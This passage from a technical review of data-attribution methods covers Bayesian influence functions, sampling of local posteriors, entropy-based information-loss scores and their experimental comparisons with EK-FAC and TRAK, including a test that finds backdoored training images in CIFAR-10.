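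*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) estimates the noise for OLMo 2, an open language model from AI2. Researchers planted documents in the training data and measured how much better the resulting model predicted them than comparable text it had not seen. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token (the usual unit of a language model's loss), and it was the same whether the comparison model had seen its data in the same order or a different one. Differences between seeds accounted for about 12% of the variance in the effect across documents. Comparing averages across seeds seems quite workable at this scale. The 12% figure covers only data order, and many documents were added at once, so the noise relative to the effect of removing a single document could be much larger.

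Influence functions predict the averages less well on a harder test than on Concrete, where correlations were near 90%. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, on random halves of a set of 4,656 text chunks. Influence functions with EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, achieved an LDS of 0.464. Seed noise explains almost none of the shortfall, because a perfect method would still reach about 0.96 with five seeds and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.39. Most of the gap must come from the method itself, perhaps because removing half of the data is too large a change for a first-order estimate.

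Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, approached the same problem by examining the content of the examples. They pre-trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with controlled splits of the data, and tested whether the examples ranked highest by three approximations of the influence function were related to the behaviour in question. On average they were, but they often did not contain the grammatical construction or the fact under study.

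These language-model results concern average effects, distances between runs, or the relevance of the top-ranked examples. Only the small experiments support the more distinctive claim that some examples mainly change the spread of outcomes. *f-INE* (2025) also defines influence as a difference between distributions over training randomness, but frames the comparison as a hypothesis test. The claim about spread can now be checked on larger models, because Vary and colleagues have published measurements from 12,000 retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers and from 8,000 fine-tuned models each for GPT-2 and BERT, an older language model, with 20 to 40 seeds for every subset. They used these measurements only to score mean influence.

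## Influence as a covariance under a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian posterior is easier to work with than a retraining distribution because removing an example drops one term from the sum of losses in the posterior's formula. We can then derive the effect on any posterior average in a few lines of calculus, without a Hessian or a second model.

Give each example a weight $\beta_i$ and write the posterior as

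$$p_\beta(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z_\beta}\, p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i L(z_i, \theta)\Big),$$

where $Z_\beta$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting $\beta_i$ to 0 removes $z_i$. When $\beta_i$ changes, the exponential contributes a factor of $-L(z_i, \theta)$ and the constant contributes the average of that loss with the opposite sign:

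$$\frac{\partial p_\beta(\theta)}{\partial \beta_i} = -\big(L(z_i, \theta) - \mathbb{E}_\beta[L(z_i, \theta)]\big)\, p_\beta(\theta).$$

Raising an example's weight therefore makes weights that fit it better than average more probable. Multiplying by the measurement and integrating over $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_\beta[m]}{\partial \beta_i}\bigg|_{\beta = 1} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[L(z_i)\, m] - \mathbb{E}[L(z_i)]\,\mathbb{E}[m]\big) = -\text{Cov}\big(L(z_i, \theta),\, m(\theta)\big).$$

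This is the Bayesian influence function. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is plus the covariance. If $m$ is a query loss and the covariance is positive, model parameters that fit $z_i$ badly also tend to fit the query badly, so $z_i$ was helping to lower the query loss.

In the earlier example of averaging 100 numbers, the posterior is a bell curve with variance 0.01. The covariance between $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ and $\theta$ is then $(\hat\theta - z)/100$, which equals the influence function's estimate. The two methods can disagree, however. Suppose $z$ equals the average and the measurement is the squared distance of $\theta$ from that average. Deleting $z$ widens the posterior without moving its centre, so the mean of the measurement rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The covariance correctly gives this increase of 0.0001, but the influence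 function gives zero because the gradient of the measurement is zero at the average.

The same calculation shows that the derivative of the posterior variance of $m$ is minus the covariance of the example's loss with $(m - \mathbb{E}[m])^2$. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) measures the change in uncertainty by entropy instead of variance.

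### Older uses of the identity

Statisticians knew this identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) states it for any smooth perturbation of a posterior, whether of the prior, the likelihood or the weight of one observation, under mild conditions that allow differentiation inside the integral. The paper lists versions going back to 1986, most of them from work on Bayesian robustness, which studies how far a conclusion depends on choices such as the prior. Variational Bayes, a fast way to approximate a posterior, often gets averages right but covariances wrong, so Giordano and his co-authors used the identity in reverse, calculating the covariances from how the averages respond to small perturbations.

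In the 1990s, other statisticians studied the deletion of single observations by reweighting draws from one posterior to reflect the removal of each observation in turn. To remove $z$, they weighted each draw in proportion to $e^{L(z, \theta)}$, which cancels that example's factor in the posterior. This is exact with unlimited draws. With a limited number, the estimate is unreliable for an influential example, because the few draws that fit it worst get most of the weight. Millar and Stewart (2007), in *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*, instead varied the weights of observations slightly. They point out that a posterior with unequal weights does not in general arise from any formal sampling model, but the derivative can still be taken.

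Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, used the covariances to estimate how much a posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. The usual method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and recomputes the posterior each time. Giordano and Broderick instead use a single set of posterior draws to compute one covariance per observation, then take the variance of these covariances. Their proof that the estimate converges to the right value covers models with a fixed number of parameters. They argue that it generally fails to converge when the number of parameters grows with the data, though it can still be a good approximation. Neural networks are closer to the second case because they often have more weights than training examples. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*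 (2026) applies the same approach to standard errors.

*W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) studies the matrix of posterior covariances between the log-likelihoods of all pairs of observations. The matrix is symmetric, so the influence of one training example on the loss of another equals the influence in the opposite direction. Its diagonal contains variances, which are never negative, so giving an example more weight can't raise its own average loss. Iba also gives a second-order formula, in which a joint third moment captures how the effect of one change in weight depends on another.

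*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same Bayesian idea but does not use a covariance. Removing an example from a posterior means dividing by that example's likelihood. In some textbook models, this amounts to subtracting the example's contribution from a fixed-length list of numbers. For example, removing $z$ from an average of 100 numbers reduces the count to 99 and the sum by $z$, which gives the new average exactly. For other models, Nickl and colleagues treat each step of a training algorithm as an update to an approximate posterior and subtract the example's contribution to that update. The influence function follows as a special case. The method also applies before training has finished, and with bell-shaped posteriors it shows that a model is most sensitive to examples on which it makes large errors and is uncertain. But it requires choosing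 the posterior's shape in advance, whereas estimating a covariance requires only samples.

### The local posterior

Sampling from the whole posterior of a deep network is generally intractable, and people usually want to know about the model they have trained. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, by Philipp Kreer and four colleagues, therefore replaces the prior with a penalty on distance from the trained weights $\theta^*$:

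$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

This is the local posterior, and the constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of localisation. The local Bayesian influence function is minus the covariance under this distribution. It describes the neighbourhood of one model. Whether models in that neighbourhood vary much as models trained with different seeds do is an empirical question.

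A model with one weight shows how this relates to the influence function. Let $u$ be the distance from the trained weight, and suppose that the total training loss has curvature 9 and that $\gamma = 1$. The local posterior is then a bell curve with variance $1/(9 + 1) = 0.1$. If the example's loss has gradient 2 and the query's loss has gradient 3, and both are straight lines near $\theta^*$, the Bayesian influence is

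$$-\text{Cov}(2u, 3u) = -6 \times 0.1 = -0.6.$$

The influence function with damping 1 gives the same result because it divides the product of the two gradients by $9 + 1$, so localisation has the same effect as damping.

Now suppose that both losses also have a second derivative of 4, so that they are $2u + 2u^2$ and $3u + 2u^2$. The covariance between a linear and a squared term is zero, because a bell curve is symmetric. The two squared terms add

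$$-\text{Cov}(2u^2, 2u^2) = -4 \times \text{Var}(u^2) = -4 \times 0.02 = -0.08,$$

for a total of $-0.68$. The influence function omits this term, because it uses only the gradients of the two losses. In most regular models the extra term becomes negligible as the dataset grows, since its size falls with the square of the posterior variance.

Deleting the example raises the average query loss by 1.36, which is not close to either figure. The example supplies 4 of the 9 units of curvature, so the local posterior shifts and widens without it. Adding Iba's second-order term to the covariance gives an estimate of 1.03. Such a large gap is unlikely for one example among thousands, but it shows that the Bayesian influence function is still a first-order estimate.

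The difference between the two methods can be much greater where the loss is flat at its minimum. Suppose the total training loss is $100u^4$, again with $\gamma = 1$. The curvature at the minimum is zero, so for gradients of 2 and 3 the damped influence function gives $-6$. But the loss rises steeply a short distance away, which keeps the variance of the local posterior at about 0.033, so the covariance is $-0.2$, a thirtieth of the influence function's value. Since flat directions are common in deep networks, this difference is the best theoretical reason to prefer the covariance.

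### Sampling the local posterior

Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary training with added noise. It works as follows:

1. Start a chain at the trained weights $\theta^*$.
2. Run the model on every training example and query of interest, and record the losses.
3. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute its average gradient $\bar g_t$.
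4. Take a step against this gradient, with a pull back towards $\theta^*$, and add random noise to every weight.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough draws, and run a few more chains from the same starting point.
6. Compute the covariance across draws between each example's losses and each query's.

The update in step 4 is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(N \bar g_t + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*)\big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t,$$

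where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\xi_t$ is standard normal noise, and $N$ is the number of examples that the training loss should count for. Without the noise, the weights would stay near the minimum. With noise of this size, they visit each region about as often as the local posterior says they should, as long as the steps are small.

In the one-weight model with a total curvature of 10, each step of size 0.01 shrinks the distance from $\theta^*$ by 5% and adds noise with variance 0.01. The variance of the distance settles at $0.01/(1 - 0.95^2) \approx 0.103$, so the estimated influence is about $-0.615$ instead of $-0.6$. Smaller steps reduce this bias, but the chain then needs more of them to explore the posterior.

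Using a limited number of draws adds a second error. The correlation between two unrelated losses, computed from 400 independent draws, has a standard deviation of 0.05, and successive draws from a chain are not independent. An example whose true correlation with the query is 0.01 would be impossible to pick out. Kreer and colleagues also use correlations because examples with highly variable losses can dominate the raw covariances. Correlations are easier to compare, but they don't estimate how much the measurement would change.

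The method may not sample a deep network's local posterior correctly. According to *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and networks can break that limit. In a two-layer linear network, the squared error is a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights, so its gradient grows with the cube of the distance. A step from far out can then overshoot to a point even farther away, and the chain diverges.

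In the absence of a proof, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The exact local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered, is known for these networks. The most accurate sampler was a version of Langevin dynamics that adapts the step size for each weight, which Kreer and colleagues also found to work better than the plain version. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the estimate of the coefficient uses only the average training loss over the draws. A sampler could get that average right and still misestimate how the losses of two particular examples vary together.

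### Tests against retraining

The main comparison is with EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature using two matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each of these matrices has a million entries, while the full curvature matrix has a trillion. EK-FAC then makes another pass over the data to correct the size of the curvature in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear gain from this correction and left it out of their experiments.

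Kreer and colleagues also included two simpler methods. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and corrects for curvature in the compressed space. Gradient similarity takes the inner product of two gradients and does not correct for curvature. They tested how well all four methods predicted the losses of ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, after retraining on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment five times with different seeds.

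The local Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, and both consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity. The Bayesian method did slightly better when the set of candidate examples was small and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when it was large. The higher-order terms in the covariance may explain the advantage on small sets, but Kreer and colleagues caution that it could also come from approximation errors in EK-FAC.

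The comparison with TRAK is not quite fair, because TRAK is designed to average over several models and here had only one. The model used for attribution was also trained for eight passes over the data, while the retrained models had a single pass. The score is a more serious concern, because the formula that Kreer and colleagues give ranks the queries for each subset instead of the subsets for each query. Some test images are hard for every model, so a method could score well by predicting which images are hard, even if it could not identify which training examples mattered. Agreement between two methods on this score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the values are not comparable with LDS values elsewhere.

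The results for a language model were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, on each of 100 random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and tested predictions for 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS on Pythia-14M |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 |
| Local Bayesian influence function | 0.110 |

The Bayesian method scored 0.110, half as high as EK-FAC and well below a method that ignores curvature, even though this was its best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to immature sampling practice and expect better samplers to close the gap. They may be right, but for now the evidence for the paper's claim of state-of-the-art accuracy comes from image classification.

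### Influence between tokens

For language models, the method can compute influences between individual tokens (words or pieces of words) without extra passes through the model. A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the tokens, so each pass already produces the per-token losses the method needs. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations were between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives".

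These examples are suggestive, but no retraining experiment supports them. When Kreer and colleagues looked for the training sequences that most influenced a whole answer about an assistant's objectives, neither their method nor EK-FAC found any that were obviously related to it. The Bayesian method favoured sequences that shared common tokens with the answer, including full stops and the words "for" and "to". The search covered only 400 sequences, which may not have included any more relevant ones.

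A strong correlation also doesn't show that the model learned one token from the other. The covariance is also defined for text the model never trained on, where it estimates the effect of adding a little of that text to the training data. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses it in this way as a general measure of similarity between examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses it to flag outputs that have little in common with a set of trusted samples.

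### When sampling is cheaper

On ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method. On the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same peak GPU memory. The test on these larger models measured only speed and memory, because retraining them many times would have taken too much compute. The Bayesian method's accuracy on Pythia-14M gives little reason to assume that its faster scores were as good as EK-FAC's.

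EK-FAC requires a lot of computation before it can score any query, because it must estimate its matrices from a large sample of data and decompose them. The compute needed to decompose a matrix grows with the cube of the layer's width. Once this is done, scoring another query takes relatively little compute. The Bayesian method needs no such preparation, but every draw requires a pass through the model for every training example and every query.

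The Pythia test used 400 training sequences, 18 queries and 2,000 draws. The sampler needed $2{,}000 \times 418 = 836{,}000$ passes to record losses, while EK-FAC had 7,200 pairs to score after preparation. EK-FAC's preparation used a million data points, moved some of the work to the CPU to save memory, and left 41 GiB of results on disk for Pythia-2.8B. A smaller preparation sample, more memory or more queries would have reduced the gap between the two methods.

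The Bayesian method needs less compute than EK-FAC for a large model when there are only a few queries and a short list of candidate examples, or when the goal is to measure influences between tokens. EK-FAC needs less compute for small models and for many queries to the same model. The Bayesian method also works with any differentiable model, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

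The sampler cannot feasibly search an entire training corpus. The current limits, according to a 2026 talk on *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, are 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion weights. Training on a text takes roughly three times as much compute as a forward pass, so 2,000 draws, each requiring a forward pass over the whole corpus, would take about as much compute as training on it 670 times. The same compute could be used to retrain the model hundreds of times, leaving out a different example each time, and measure the effects directly.

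### Settings that change the question

Taking more draws can reduce sampling error, but the user must still choose the localisation $\gamma$ and the effective number of examples $N$. Both are part of the definition of the local posterior, and therefore of influence. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way of choosing them.

The choice of $\gamma$ can change which example ranks first. Suppose a model has two weights, and its training loss has curvature 9 along the first and 0 along the second. Example A has gradient 3 along the first, example B has gradient 1 along the second, and the query has gradient 1 along both. With $\gamma = 1$, the covariances are $3/(9+1) = 0.3$ for A and $1/(0+1) = 1$ for B. With $\gamma = 10$, they are $3/(9+10) \approx 0.16$ for A and $1/(0+10) = 0.1$ for B. So B has more influence when $\gamma = 1$ and A has more when $\gamma = 10$, even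 with perfect sampling.

In practice, the chosen values of $N$ and $\gamma$ are far from those of an ordinary posterior. The CIFAR-10 experiments set $N$ to 200, for a training set of 47,500 images, and $\gamma$ to 10,000. Kreer and colleagues justify choosing $N$ separately by noting that the effective amount of data in ordinary training need not equal the size of the dataset. With these values, localisation outweighs the training loss in every direction where the average loss has curvature below 50. The local posterior is then nearly round in those directions, and the covariance behaves much like gradient similarity. The covariance still beat gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, so the remaining directions or the higher-order terms must have contributed something.

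The LDS on CIFAR-10 hardly changed over a wide range of settings, provided the chains converged and the first 100 draws were discarded, but on Pythia-14M it was sensitive to the settings. The settings may also explain why, for a picture of a lemon, the Bayesian method scored pictures of oranges as helpful while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. They suggest that a wider or narrower local posterior may pick up one effect or the other. If so, even the sign of an influence depends on the scale at which one measures it, but they have not yet tested this by varying the settings.

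### Influence during training

Unlike the influence function, the covariance does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, so it also applies to checkpoints saved during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) uses the covariance to study how influence changes as a model learns.

Their theory concerns moments when a posterior divides its probability between two kinds of solution, with a share $\pi$ on the first. The covariance then has two parts:

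$$\text{Cov}(L(z), m) = \text{average covariance within each kind} + \pi(1 - \pi)\,\Delta_z\, \Delta_m.$$

Here $\Delta_z$ is the difference in average loss on $z$ between the two kinds of solution, and $\Delta_m$ is the difference in the average measurement. If both differences are 1, the second part is 0.25 when the two kinds are equally probable and less than 0.05 when one kind has 95% of the probability. Lee and colleagues therefore predict that influence can peak or change sign while a model moves from one kind of solution to the other, and that the peak will be largest for examples on which the two kinds disagree most.

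They first tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants, starting with the broadest distinctions. Training on "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals, but later hindered it, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern over time. Leaving an example out for only a short period had the greatest effect when its influence was at its peak. This is good causal evidence, but the network is simple enough to analyse by hand.

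An experiment with Pythia language models measured how tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text influence one another. This influence began to change after about 128 training steps, grew until about step 30,000 and then fell, which matches earlier findings on when the models acquire the mechanism for copying such patterns. In a separate intervention, giving these patterns more weight sped up the mechanism's development more when done just as the mechanism began to form than when done earlier.

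The theory is only loosely linked to these measurements. Lee and colleagues identify the difference between Bayesian learning and actual training as the main theoretical gap. The predicted peak also requires a posterior that covers both kinds of solution, while a local posterior stays close to one checkpoint and may contain only one of them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns that because the local posterior changes with the checkpoint, a rise in the score over time can reflect a change in the distribution as well as in the example's effect. That paper therefore compares the original and rewritten versions of a response at the same checkpoint, using the same draws for both, and only then checks whether the difference persists through training.

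## Influence as information lost about a prediction

Removing a training example can change both a prediction and the posterior uncertainty about it. The Bayesian influence function estimates the change in a posterior average. Tailor and colleagues instead score a set of examples by how much removing it would increase uncertainty about the model's output at the query.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Write $f_*$ for the model's output at the query and $S$ for the set of examples to remove. The information loss is

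$$\text{InfoLoss}(S) = H[f_* \mid D \setminus S] - H[f_* \mid D].$$

A normal distribution with variance $v$ has entropy $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e v)$. The constants cancel in the difference, so if $v_*(A)$ is the variance of $f_*$ given the examples in $A$,

$$\text{InfoLoss}(S) = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{v_*(D \setminus S)}{v_*(D)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and doubling the variance costs 0.35 nats.

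In the earlier example of averaging 100 numbers, the posterior variance is 1/100 with all of them and 1/99 without one. The information loss is therefore $\frac{1}{2}\log(100/99)$, or about 0.005 nats, for every number in the dataset. A number far from the rest scores no higher than a typical one, whereas the influence function would rank it first.

### A Gaussian process built from gradients

A trained network has one set of weights and gives one output for each query, so it has no entropy to compare. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with a simpler model. They approximate the network near its trained weights as a linear function of the weights, and let the weights vary according to a bell curve. The outputs at any set of inputs then have a joint normal distribution, which makes the simpler model a Gaussian process. Before it sees any data, the covariance between its outputs at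 two inputs is the inner product of the network's gradients there:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla f(x)^\top \nabla f(x').$$

This is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same small changes in the weights would move both outputs.

Now suppose that each training label equals the output plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The standard formula for the variance at the query is

$$v_*(A) = k_{**} - k_{A*}^\top (K_A + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_{A*},$$

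where $k_{**}$ is the variance before any data, $k_{A*}$ lists the covariances between the examples and the query, and $K_A$ contains the covariances among the examples. The labels do not appear in the formula. They matter only indirectly, because training on them produced the weights at which one computes the gradients. For classifiers, Tailor and colleagues treat the classes as numbers and use the same regression formula.

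A full gradient has one entry per model weight. Random projection reduces each gradient to 4,096 numbers for the image classifiers in the experiments and 20,480 for BERT.

### Scores for a single example

For a single example $x$, the information loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{c^2}{v_*(D)\,(\sigma^2 - v_x)}\right),$$

where $c$ is the posterior covariance between the outputs at $x$ and at the query, and $v_x$ is the posterior variance at $x$. The covariance is squared, so the score has no sign and cannot show whether the example helped or hurt the prediction.

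The formula resembles the normalised influence score in *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), which divides an example's influence on the query by the square root of its influence on itself to stop outliers from dominating. With ordinary influence functions, the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images included only 4,869 distinct images. The network gave the correct label of these images an average probability of 0.51, so many of them were mislabelled or unusual. With normalised scores, there were 26,430 distinct images, and the average probability was 0.93.

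Tailor and colleagues offer an explanation for models with one output. The gradient of an example's loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by the residual, the gap between output and label. A mislabelled example has a large residual and therefore a large influence. Normalising puts the residual in both the numerator and the denominator, so its size cancels but its sign remains. The sign is needed to tell helpful examples from harmful ones, so the paper's claim that the result no longer depends on the label is slightly too strong. An uncertain example has a large $v_x$, which lowers its normalised influence but raises its information loss.

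### Two identical examples

Suppose a dataset consists of two identical examples that also match the query. The output has variance 1 before any data, and the noise variance is 0.01. The output variance is then 0.0099 with one copy and 0.0050 with both. Removing one copy roughly doubles the variance, a loss of 0.34 nats. Removing both returns the variance to 1, a loss of 2.65 nats, which is almost four times the sum of the single scores. Someone who looked only at the single scores would think neither example mattered much, although the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

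It is therefore necessary to score whole sets, but there are far too many sets to try, and each information loss requires a calculation over nearly all the training data. Tailor and colleagues avoid the second problem by using information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from training on $S$ alone:

$$\text{InfoGain}(S) = H[f_*] - H[f_* \mid S] = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{k_{**}}{v_*(S)}.$$

| Score in nats | Noise variance 0.01 | Noise variance 100 |
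|---|---|---|
| Information loss, one copy | 0.344 | 0.00493 |
| Information gain, one copy | 2.308 | 0.00498 |
| Either score, both copies | 2.652 | 0.00990 |

At low noise, single information gains err in the opposite direction from single losses. Their sum, 4.62 nats, counts the same information twice.

At high noise the two scores agree, and a lemma in the paper shows that this holds generally. For sets of a fixed size, both scores equal

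$$\frac{1}{2 k_{**} \sigma^2} \sum_{x \in S} k(x, x_*)^2$$

plus terms that shrink as $1/\sigma^4$. If one set has the largest sum, both scores rank it first once the noise is high enough.

The lemma is correct, but the shared term is a sum over examples, so duplicates no longer matter in the regime where the lemma guarantees agreement. The best set there contains the examples whose gradients have the largest squared inner products with the query's. The noise must also be so high that even the full training set barely reduces the uncertainty. In a test with a small network and two CIFAR-10 classes, sets chosen by information gain achieved nearly the same information loss as sets chosen directly for information loss once $\sigma^2$ reached 10,000.

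### Choosing a set greedily

To build a set, the algorithm adds one example at a time, always the one that most reduces the variance at the query. If $A$ is the set chosen so far, this is the example with the largest value of

$$\frac{c_A(x)^2}{\sigma^2 + v_A(x)}.$$

Here $c_A(x)$ is the covariance between $x$ and the query, and $v_A(x)$ is the variance at $x$, both after conditioning on $A$. In the low-noise example, the first copy scores 0.99. The second copy's score then drops to 0.005, so an example with even a little new information would score higher.

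Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, use nearly the same rule to choose fine-tuning data for a language model's prompt. When the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's age and number of children, a search for the most similar texts returned one giving his age and then one giving his date of birth. Their greedy rule returned a text giving his age and then one giving his number of children. They also found that a higher noise setting favours relevance and a lower one favours variety, as the lemma would suggest.

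Tailor and colleagues also derive a faster version that leaves out $v_A(x)$. Each step then becomes a search for the largest squared inner product, which a vector database can do without scanning every example. After each choice, the algorithm removes the part of the query's gradient that the chosen examples already account for. This version overestimates an example's contribution by a fraction $v_A(x)/\sigma^2$, so it too is most accurate when noise is high.

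Information gain is not submodular in general, although they state that it is. Submodularity would mean that an example never adds more to a set than to a subset of it, and greedy selection would then achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible gain. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the target is the sum of three independent standard normal variables, two of which can be observed. Either observation alone provides 0.203 nats, but together they provide 0.549. The Gaussian process can reproduce this pattern at any noise level, with three weights in place of the three variables.

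Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, assume submodularity, which holds exactly for information gain in Gaussian processes when the available examples are among the prediction targets. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, prove a weaker guarantee that does not require submodularity. It applies to the share of variance that greedy selection explains, and it approaches 63% as the noise grows.

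### Three experiments

Tailor and colleagues tested information loss, information gain and the faster version against EK-FAC, TRAK, gradient similarity, random choice and representation similarity, which compares the features in a network's last hidden layer. Every method had access only to the final trained model.

One experiment tested whether removing the top-ranked examples changes a prediction. For each correctly classified query, it removed a set of training examples with the same label, retrained the model, and checked whether the model now got the query wrong. It used 100 queries each for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 50 for BERT on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The largest removed sets had 1,200 examples for ResNet-9, 300 for the small network and 120 for BERT.

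On Fashion-MNIST, the three information scores caused more errors than any other method at every set size. They also led on CIFAR-10, but TRAK was very close. On RTE, EK-FAC tended to lead for smaller sets, and information loss and information gain caught up for larger ones. These are good results for scores that do not aim to predict the loss, but the comparison favoured them. Tailor and colleagues tuned $\sigma^2$ on held-out queries by measuring the effect of actual removals, while EK-FAC used a standard rule for its damping and TRAK had one model instead of its usual ensemble. They also restricted the search to examples with the query's label, which supplied information that the new scores lack, and they acknowledge that this may have helped those scores.

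In the second experiment, Tailor and colleagues planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10. They added a small pattern, different for each class, to the corner of 50 training images per class, 1% of the data, and changed the labels of these images to the next class. The trained model misclassified nearly every test image with a pattern, and the task was to find the 50 training images responsible. Recall is the share of these 50 images that appear in a method's top 50. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first of these images in the method's ranking, so it is 1/2 if the first one is in second place.

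| Method | Recall | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Representation similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain (exact and faster versions) | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |

The influence methods probably failed because the model had learned the backdoor almost perfectly, which leaves the planted images with tiny residuals and therefore tiny loss gradients. The information scores use gradients of the output, which do not contain the residual. Normalised influence would also cancel the residual, but it was not among the baselines, so the advantage of the information scores may come from normalising rather than from measuring information. Representation similarity did about as well without modelling the effect of removing training data,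 so the task is a weak test of counterfactual accuracy.

The third experiment tested which small training sets (coresets) allow accurate retraining. Tailor and colleagues used 500 CIFAR-10 test images as queries, selected between 100 and 5,000 training images, retrained ResNet-9 on them, and measured accuracy on the other test images. With 500 training images, accuracy was 35.3% for information gain, 30.8% for random choice, 23.2% for EK-FAC and 15.7% for TRAK. With 1,000, it was 44.2% for information gain and 40.8% for random choice. Much of the baselines' deficit came from choosing too many images of some classes. Selecting equal numbers from each class improved their accuracy substantially, but it remained below that of both versions of information gain.

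Information loss did much worse than information gain on this task, and the case of two identical examples suggests why. Once the algorithm has removed one copy, removing the other loses a lot of information about the prediction, so information loss favours selecting all the copies. This is useful for finding 50 images with the same planted pattern, but wasteful when choosing a small training set.

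### Uncertainty from a single model

The main objection to this approach is that its uncertainty comes from a Gaussian process fitted around one trained model. Information loss compares two variances that no one has observed in retrained models, whereas variance influence uses the spread of outcomes across seeds. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that the uncertainty from one network's tangent kernel omits the kernel's variation across random initial weights. The calculation also keeps the gradients fixed when it removes examples, although retraining would change them.

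Even for very wide networks, where the Gaussian process is easiest to justify, the two kinds of spread can differ. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) compares approximations to both and finds that, in a case where the formulas simplify, the posterior variance is always larger than the variance across random initial weights. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a Gaussian process to model training randomness, and checks the model against attacks that try to detect whether an example was in the training data. Tailor and colleagues did not test whether predictions vary more between seeds after examples are removed. In their experiment on changed predictions, they kept the initial weights and data order fixed to isolate the effect of the missing examples.

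Information loss also does not predict how the query loss would change, and Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only indirectly related to accuracy. They prefer this target because they see attribution as identifying which data resolve the uncertainty about a prediction, and they do not want an example to score higher because its label is noisy. They also work with only the final model. For this setting, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) recasts attribution as measuring the model's sensitivity to its training examples.

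This is a reasonable choice for showing a user the examples behind a prediction, but a poor one for finding mislabelled data. With these gradients and a fixed $\sigma^2$, an example gets the same score whether its label is right or wrong, and no example can increase the uncertainty. *Forgetting to Improve* (Wendl, Englesson et al., 2026) shows that both properties depend on keeping the noise level fixed. If the noise level is re-estimated from the remaining labels after each removal, removing examples that fit the model badly can make its predictions more certain.

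## Influence as an effect that stands out from training noise

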